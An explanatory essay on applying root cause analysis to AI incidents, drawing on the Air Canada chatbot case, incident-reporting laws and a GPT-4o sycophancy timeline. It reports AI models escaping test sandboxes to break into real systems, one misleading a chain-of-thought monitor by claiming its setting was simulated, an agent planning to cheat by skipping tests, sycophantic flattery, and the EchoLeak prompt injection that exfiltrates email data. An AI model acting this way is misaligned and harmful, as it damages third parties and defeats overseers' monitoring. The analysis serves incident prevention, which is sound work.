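# Root cause analysis and case studies for anticipating unintended harms of deployed AI

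## What root cause analysis is, and what changes when the system is an AI

Root cause analysis is a set of methods for finding out why something went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. An investigator starts from a harm or a near miss, works back through the conditions that produced it, and looks for the ones that somebody could change. Aviation authorities, factories and hospitals have used these methods for decades. Researchers and regulators are now adapting them, along with case-study methods from social science, to explain harms that AI systems have already caused and to anticipate others before a system is deployed.

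For example, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the refund, but did not get it. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

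The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, but it did not determine where the wrong rule came from. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was running, so a language model may have made the rule up, or an employee may have typed in an outdated one. These two causes would need quite different fixes.

### The basic terms

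Most work on AI borrows its definitions from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI **incident** as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so Moffatt's case qualifies. Harm from misuse and harm from two AI systems interacting also qualify. A **hazard** is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions.

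A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but it helps to distinguish the two. A near miss happened at a particular time and left traces, while a hazard can be a standing circumstance that lasts for years without incident, such as a chatbot whose answers nobody compares with company policy. Safety engineers take near misses seriously because often only luck kept them from becoming accidents. NASA (2000) required its staff to report and investigate close calls to fix their root causes before a recurrence did serious harm.

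Definitions of an AI "incident" vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harms, while the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, even if nobody is harmed. Anyone comparing incident counts from two sources should first check how each defines an incident.

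To decide what belongs in an explanation, investigators apply a **counterfactual test**: would the incident still have happened without this factor? A working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2008) quotes the agency's manual, which similarly describes a cause as something whose removal would have prevented the event or softened its consequences. The chatbot's wrong answer passes this test, but so do Moffatt's failure to open the linked page and the grandmother's death, since Moffatt would have lost nothing without either one. The test therefore separates relevant from irrelevant factors but doesn't rank them. It also fails when two factors were each sufficient to cause the harm, because the harm would still have happened without either one alone, so the test wrongly rules out both.

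A **contributing factor** is anything that made the incident possible, more likely or worse. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2016), the international standard for air accident inquiries, defines it as something without which the event would have been less likely or less severe. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, argues for replacing "cause" with this term altogether, because journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and take it as a verdict on somebody. Pilots have an obvious interest in avoiding blame, but investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries already avoid the word "cause".

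A **root cause** is a contributing factor far enough back in the causal chain that removing it would prevent a class of similar incidents. Under *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, a manual for operators of industrial facilities, investigators work back until they reach a reason whose correction would also prevent similar events at their other facilities, then select one root cause. Requiring exactly one is hard to defend, since there may be several.

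A **corrective action** is a change made because of what an investigation found. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Rewriting the answer about bereavement fares would fix only that answer. If the deeper problem was that nobody checked the chatbot's answers against the policy pages, a routine check would also catch mistakes about baggage, cancellations and other topics.

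### From factories to hospitals

Japanese manufacturers developed some of the best-known tools of root cause analysis in the first half of the twentieth century, including the "five whys", the practice of repeatedly asking "why?" about a stopped machine. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many losses came from human factors and avoidable design flaws. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through combinations of causes.

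Civil aviation built institutions around the same idea. ICAO adopted its first standards for accident inquiries in 1951. Later editions make prevention the sole objective of an investigation. They also keep investigations separate from any proceeding about blame or liability, because people who fear punishment tell investigators less. Moffatt's tribunal was deciding liability, which is one reason its decision contains so little about the chatbot.

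Hospitals adopted root cause analysis later. In 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began to require one after the most serious kinds of patient harm, and US federal rules now call for one when transplant patients die or grafts fail. The practice is still new in AI, and Sidhu and colleagues described incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" in 2026. A year earlier, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

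### Three pictures of how accidents happen

An investigator's findings depend a good deal on how they think accidents happen. The oldest model is a chain of events, which the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich drew in 1931 as a row of falling dominoes. An investigator using this model puts the events in order and looks for a link to break. In Moffatt's case, the chain runs from the question to the wrong answer, then the booking, then the rejected claim, and the obvious link to break is the wrong answer.

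Causal chains work better for machinery, where a worn shaft reliably starves a bearing of oil, than for people. *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis*, a handbook for investigators, gives the example of blaming workers' shortcuts on time pressure. This is easy to write, but workers under time pressure often take no shortcuts, so the explanation predicts very little.

The psychologist James Reason proposed a different model, now known as the Swiss cheese model. An organisation has several defences, each with weaknesses, like slices of cheese with holes. Harm gets through when the holes line up. A hole may come from somebody's slip at the moment of the accident or from a management decision years earlier. The investigator lists every safeguard that should have stopped the harm and asks why each one did not. In Moffatt's case, the safeguards to examine are any checks on the chatbot before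 launch, the link to the correct page, and the telephone agent who quoted a fare of about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that this agent said anything about claiming after travel.

The Swiss cheese model can lead people to multiply failure rates as if safeguards failed independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss one error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if a single budget cut has weakened all of them, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) faults the model for treating failures as random. That seems a little harsh on Reason, whose model includes older, hidden weaknesses that can weaken several safeguards at once, but it is a fair criticism of the many risk calculations that only multiply small probabilities together.

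Kroll and colleagues prefer a third picture, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which an accident is a loss of control in a whole system. "Control" covers everything that keeps the system within safe limits, including managers' instructions, regulations, software and the feedback each controller gets about the system's state. Accidents can then happen even when every component meets its specification, because the specifications do not fit together. An investigator looks for missing instructions, missing feedback, and decision-makers who misunderstood the system's state. At Air Canada, an investigator would ask who was responsible for the chatbot's content, whether that person heard about policy changes, and whether complaints from misinformed customers reached them. CAST, a method for investigating accidents, applies this picture.

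Investigators who use the third picture find causes that the other two miss, but they have more work to do. The inquiry has no clear stopping point, since managers work within budgets and markets shape those budgets. Claims about organisational pressure are also harder to check than claims about a broken component. For AI, the extra work often seems worthwhile because so many incidents involve no broken component.

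### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Presumably nobody at Air Canada intended to mislead a grieving customer. The people responsible did not foresee the harm, but they could have, since anyone who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have noticed the conflict. When the knowledge existed or was easy to get, the remedy is to bring it to someone with the power to act. When nobody could have known, the remedy is to limit the damage through gradual release, close monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the system.

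Kroll and colleagues argue that people call far too many disasters unforeseeable. In cases such as Bhopal, Fukushima and the space shuttle Challenger, they say, the hazards were well known beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. Conditions inside the organisation obscured and undermined the safety concerns, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls "normalization of deviance".

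This evidence is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once one knows it. An investigator who knows that a seal failed will look for the memo about seals and won't read the memos about the many other parts that worked. A warning in the files does show that somebody could foresee the harm, but whether the people in charge should have acted on it depends partly on how many equally worrying memos they had received.

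Some harms from AI are clearly foreseeable. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that the stand-in had introduced it. It is less clear whether other harms are foreseeable. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release cover failures somebody has anticipated, whereas real use brings new attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that appears only after release.

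The healthcare model also shows how investigating one harm can help anticipate others. Once investigators know that spending is a poor measure of need, they can search for the same substitution in other hospitals' software, including software that has not yet harmed anyone. But the same cause may behave differently in another system. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently there, in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Like a good record, a diagnosis may not carry over from one system to another, so investigators have to check it again in each new setting.

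### What is different about AI

A **model** is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into an output. A **system prompt** is text that a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. An **agent** is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Ordinary code, called **scaffolding**, passes material between the model and those tools. A **transcript** is the full record of one run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The **chain of thought** is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, and it may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

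Researchers disagree about how new the problem is. Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as an alien technology that needs its own safety science. They have the stronger argument on organisational causes, because rushed work and suppressed bad news are the same in a software company as in a chemical plant. The differences are mostly in the narrower task of explaining why a system produced a particular output.

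When an AI system causes harm, often no part of it is broken. The healthcare model could do its assigned task of predicting costs accurately and still cause harm. Older systems can fail this way too, but an investigator should be more prepared for it with AI.

Developers also usually run language models with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000. A tester who tries 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), while a company that handles a million conversations a day will produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily. If one line in the system prompt raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, deleting it would prevent about nine in ten of the harmful answers, but nobody can say for certain whether it would have prevented a particular one. ICAO's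 definition of a contributing factor, which refers to probability, therefore fits this situation better than the strict counterfactual test does.

AI systems are also harder to inspect. A programmer can find the line of a conventional program that holds a refund rule, but in a language model, whatever corresponds to that rule is spread across billions of numbers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, whose best guess was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, sometimes helps. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But researchers have also found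 that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the misbehaviour, so investigators need other evidence too.

AI systems also change quickly, and a small edit can have wide effects. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and the faulty version may then be lost. In aviation, ICAO obliges states to keep a crashed aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. A company that updates its chatbot after a complaint may help the next customer but destroy the evidence needed to investigate the failure.

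Finally, several parties usually share the responsibility. One company develops the model, another deploys it in a product, and a user gives it a task. Ezell and colleagues describe a prompt injection in which malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send a user's private data to a stranger. Screening inputs better or blocking the page would have helped, but different parties may be in a position to do each. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Even when parties accept their share of responsibility, the evidence is scattered. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, and that none of them can see the whole incident.

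## Deciding what to investigate, who does it and which records to keep

A company whose chatbot handles a million conversations a day cannot investigate every bad answer. Before anything goes wrong, it needs rules for which answers to investigate and which records to keep, because nobody can study a transcript that the company has already deleted.

### What should trigger an investigation

Deaths, serious injuries and large losses justify a full inquiry at almost any cost. But if a company investigates only severe harms, luck determines which failures it examines.

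Investigating near misses corrects for this. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time, but it treated both events as near misses, investigated them and put more money into security. Sidhu and colleagues found that other high-risk industries build near-miss tracking into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

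A new kind of failure also deserves attention even when it does little damage, because it probably reveals a gap in the tests. A failure that keeps coming back deserves attention too. If a chatbot misquotes a fare to 2,000 customers who lose 50 dollars each, the total is 100,000 dollars, over a hundred times what Air Canada paid Moffatt. If the company logs these as 2,000 separate minor complaints, none may reach its threshold for an inquiry, so it should count by type of failure as well as by customer. There is no agreed way to do this. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many.

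Someone then has to sort real incidents from false alarms, which is hard when incidents are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers will receive about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of the conversations they read will be harmless. Reviewers in this position learn to dismiss flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a version of this in training, where automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training environments but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

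### How incidents come to light

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. The monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and engineers took about 70% longer on average to bring AI incidents under control than other incidents.

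Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, but Microsoft had also adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor the researchers reproduce raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If a chatbot promptly gives a customer the wrong refund rule, the request still counts as successful, so somebody has to read the answer to notice the error.

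The 38.3% figure may not hold for harmful answers, because most of the serious incidents in the study were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output. The share that people find first could well be higher for harmful answers. The study also covers only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the number of harmful answers that nobody finds is unknown.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Most of the developers offered outsiders rewards for finding security flaws, and about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to monitor or trace outputs once they reach other companies' products. Some harms are so diffuse that neither the developer nor the deployer can detect them, so discovery depends on the people affected.

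Sometimes a company investigates its own models only because a competitor has had an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar.

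### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of tests in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but within a day staff had found three incidents in which Claude had accessed the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had known that the connection was open. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

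To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and this approach missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

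The first search missed the fourth incident because it was not in the 141,006 runs the agent read, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. When the original fault is a mistaken belief about which machines are online, investigators should not use that belief to decide where to search. They can check network logs or, as Anthropic eventually did, search everything for traces of a connection.

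Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring but a weak test of the wider search. A search that detects only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24), and one that detects half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be to plant, say, 100 altered transcripts containing different kinds of simulated break-in and count how many the search finds. Because the first stage selected for internet access, the result is little evidence about harm a model might do inside a closed network.

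It seems sensible to have at least one reviewer that sees only the model's actions, because the model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested whether newer monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run would have caught the three original incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, reasoning that Anthropic later judged to be biased, and the monitor treated this claim as true. A filter that searches for web addresses isn't affected by such claims, but it leaves millions of transcripts to be reviewed some other way.

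This would not have taken until July if somebody had been reading the transcripts as they came in. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. A company that samples 1% of its runs at random has only about a 7% chance of picking at least one of seven particular runs (1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 0.07).

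Outside investigators face the same problem of volume. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents posted to a shared message board. They used AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

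### Matching records to causes

Once investigators have found an incident, they need records that let them distinguish between possible causes. Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for AI agents. They adapt methods that aviation investigators use for human error and divide causes into three groups.

**System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. The training data may be false, poisoned or full of private information. Feedback during training can also cause problems, for instance when users reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The learning method can make a model memorise things it shouldn't or forget things it needs. The system prompt may be vague or accidentally encourage bad behaviour, and the scaffolding may fail to screen out malicious input.

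**Contextual factors** are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be unclear, conflict with other instructions or come with too little time or money. Tools may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. The information the agent relies on may be missing, out of date or planted by an attacker. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer-support agent usually looks up a person's orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order system limits the number of requests.

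**Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handles the task, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Their example is a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or write the right code but leave out error handling (execution).

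System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" hasn't explained why it misunderstood, just as blaming a crash on pilot error doesn't explain why the pilot erred. The categories also overlap. A badly specified reward can count as a system factor or as a poor definition of the task, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best points to a fix. That is reasonable for a single case, but it will make it harder to count how often each type occurs across cases.

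The scheme is probably most useful as a guide to record-keeping. Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes that it can help to identify:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
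| Model's written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times, identifiers and locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| System artifacts, such as scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
| Settings, such as version and random seed (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model and system (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
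| Tool records: version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

Some of the "no" entries look too strict. User prompts surely bear on cognitive errors too, since an investigator can hardly tell whether an agent misread a request without seeing the request. But the general pattern is convincing. Evidence about cognitive errors comes almost entirely from the record of the run, so a company that deletes its transcripts won't be able to say what the agent did, even if it keeps design documents that show what the agent was like.

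Ezell and colleagues don't expect every incident report to include all of this. They think the report should name the exact model and version, give settings that are not sensitive, describe the tools and include an edited log. The developer or deployer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and supply them if investigators ask. These records should include the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, including who approved a change and which safeguards the company believed it had.

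### What EchoLeak leaves undecided

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant can read a user's email, so an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outside researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

Public information is enough for a partial account of the Copilot incident. Among the system factors, Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from being sent out. The main contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox that any stranger could send email to. But public information doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a genuine user request, or it may have recognised them as suspect and followed them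 anyway.

The remedy depends on whether the model could tell where the instructions came from. If it could not, Microsoft could label or separate text from outside. If it could tell and obeyed anyway, labels would do little, and the model would need further training or tighter limits on what it could send. To find out which happened, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. They would also need documentation of the defences before and after the fix to judge whether the fix blocked the whole class of attack or only this email.

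### How long to keep records

Most companies delete logs on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Harms can take longer than 30 days to surface. The chatbot Moffatt used told him he had 90 days to claim a refund, so a customer who waited the full period would have found the problem two months after a 30-day log was deleted. Anthropic was able to find its January incident in August because it generally keeps records of its tests.

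Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period for keeping logs, which a company extends when an investigation looks likely. They would also keep logs for longer where an agent handles money, has access to users' accounts or processes dangerous information, even if nobody has reported a problem. This is better than keeping all logs for the same period, but it relies on the company guessing correctly where harm will occur.

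Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores nothing unless the law requires it. Hospitals and law firms have obvious reasons to want this, but if something goes wrong, nobody may be able to investigate it fully. Ezell and colleagues argue that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some incidents among these customers, such as deliberate misuse. Those rules don't help with accidents. As a compromise, customers could keep the logs on their own systems, and an investigator could ask for them.

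Keeping every record is risky because transcripts contain medical questions, passwords and private correspondence. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Copies held by outside investigators give attackers another target, as the attempts on METR's systems show.

Records can also disappear during the repair. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed any code. Engineers under pressure often restored an earlier version because it was quicker. Somebody should save the faulty version and its settings before anyone replaces it.

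### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now impose deadlines for reporting AI incidents: Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions and give the deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
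| EU code of practice | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the code is a voluntary way to meet them. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

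The rules differ more in what they require about causes. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain why an event qualifies and describe it briefly, but not to find a root cause. The RAISE Act borrows California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of the act covered disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, along with certain events that raised the risk of one. The EU rules require more, since Article 73 obliges the provider to investigate. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Commission's reporting templates, the provider reports early on what went wrong and the likely cause, and gives definitive root causes in the final report.

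Leaving root causes until later is sensible. Anthropic had every transcript and could rerun its own models, but still took about seven weeks to publish a full analysis, which revised its first explanation. Regulators should treat a cause that a company names after two days as a guess.

The definitions also leave gaps. Probably none of Anthropic's four incidents would qualify under SB 53, based on the facts it has published, because nobody was hurt and the models did not try to hide what they had done. Yet break-ins at several real organisations that went unnoticed for up to seven months seem like the sort of near miss a regulator would want to hear about.

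### Who should investigate

The developer can investigate fastest and has the best access. No outsider could have found Anthropic's first three incidents in a day. But Ezell and colleagues point out that developers' internal analyses are mostly private, follow no common standard and get no outside check, and that companies have little incentive to share some of what they find. Anthropic's first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the first version reflected better on its product, and outsiders had to take most of it on trust.

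A deployer knows things the developer does not, such as how its staff use the system, what tools it has connected and which customers have complained. Air Canada could find out who updated its bereavement policy more easily than any model developer could. But a deployer that rents a model usually cannot inspect the model's training or rerun a version the developer has withdrawn. Each party also has a motive to blame the other's part of the system. Anthropic and Irregular avoided some of this by working together, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

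The third option is to invite an outsider. METR did the most prominent work of this kind in 2026, on terms that varied considerably. For the Hugging Face inquiry, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI chose which dates and questions the inquiry covered, excluded earlier incidents in training and its own planned remedies, and could redact any non-public information. After complaints about gaps in the data, it invited the team back twice and provided more data.

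METR's investigators wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, though not incident investigations, show how much the terms of access and publication matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. By November METR had far more access and the right to disclose that there had been redactions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed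 the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers learned that evidence was missing but could not weigh it themselves.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, but does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets it hear confidential information from employees. METR's own list of what such work requires is longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments,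 interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to answer. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November about whether a threshold had been crossed, so the claim that it is no check at all seems too strong.

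A standing accident board could investigate without being invited. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and can compel evidence but has no power to regulate the industries it examines. When METR's Hugging Face findings appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms. The reader wanted companies to give a neutral investigator the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, and suggested requiring this by law for incidents above a set level of severity.

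Such a board could interview people at several companies about a single incident, which would help when the evidence is spread among a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider. It could also keep the same staff from one case to the next, and keep its inquiries separate from questions of blame. But Ezell and colleagues warn that public bodies may lack the technical expertise, and that no secure system yet exists for sharing sensitive incident data. A board that had to learn how each company's models work would be slow, and the company might replace the model before the board reported. The board could borrow experts from the company under investigation, as the NTSB does with manufacturers, but it would then be less independent of that company.

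Insurers could apply pressure sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Many of the contributors work in insurance and would gain from a larger market for it, but the incentive is real, because a company that needs logs to get its claim paid will keep them. Others can learn from the report only if the insurer shares it.

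## Tracing causes with timelines, why-questions and fault trees

Once investigators have the records, they usually put the events in order, ask why each one happened, and then check whether the proposed causes made a difference. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good practice case because the company published two accounts of it within about a week and its employees later told journalists more. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user **sycophancy**.

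### Building the timeline

Each row of a timeline should hold one event, its date and the source of the information. Investigators should also note when people learned of each event, because something OpenAI discovered on a Sunday cannot explain a decision it made the Thursday before.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of its two accounts. Others come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The date of the first account comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

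| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders get puzzling emails from users who feel that ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version that employees call GG | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Before 24 April | The next version, HH, does well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users | OpenAI |
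| Before 24 April | Some expert testers report that the model feels slightly off | OpenAI |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to everyone | OpenAI |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and edits the system prompt late that night | OpenAI |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account | VentureBeat |
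| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account | OpenAI |

The sources conflict on what the testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal report. An investigator should enter both in the timeline and ask for the channel's dated messages.

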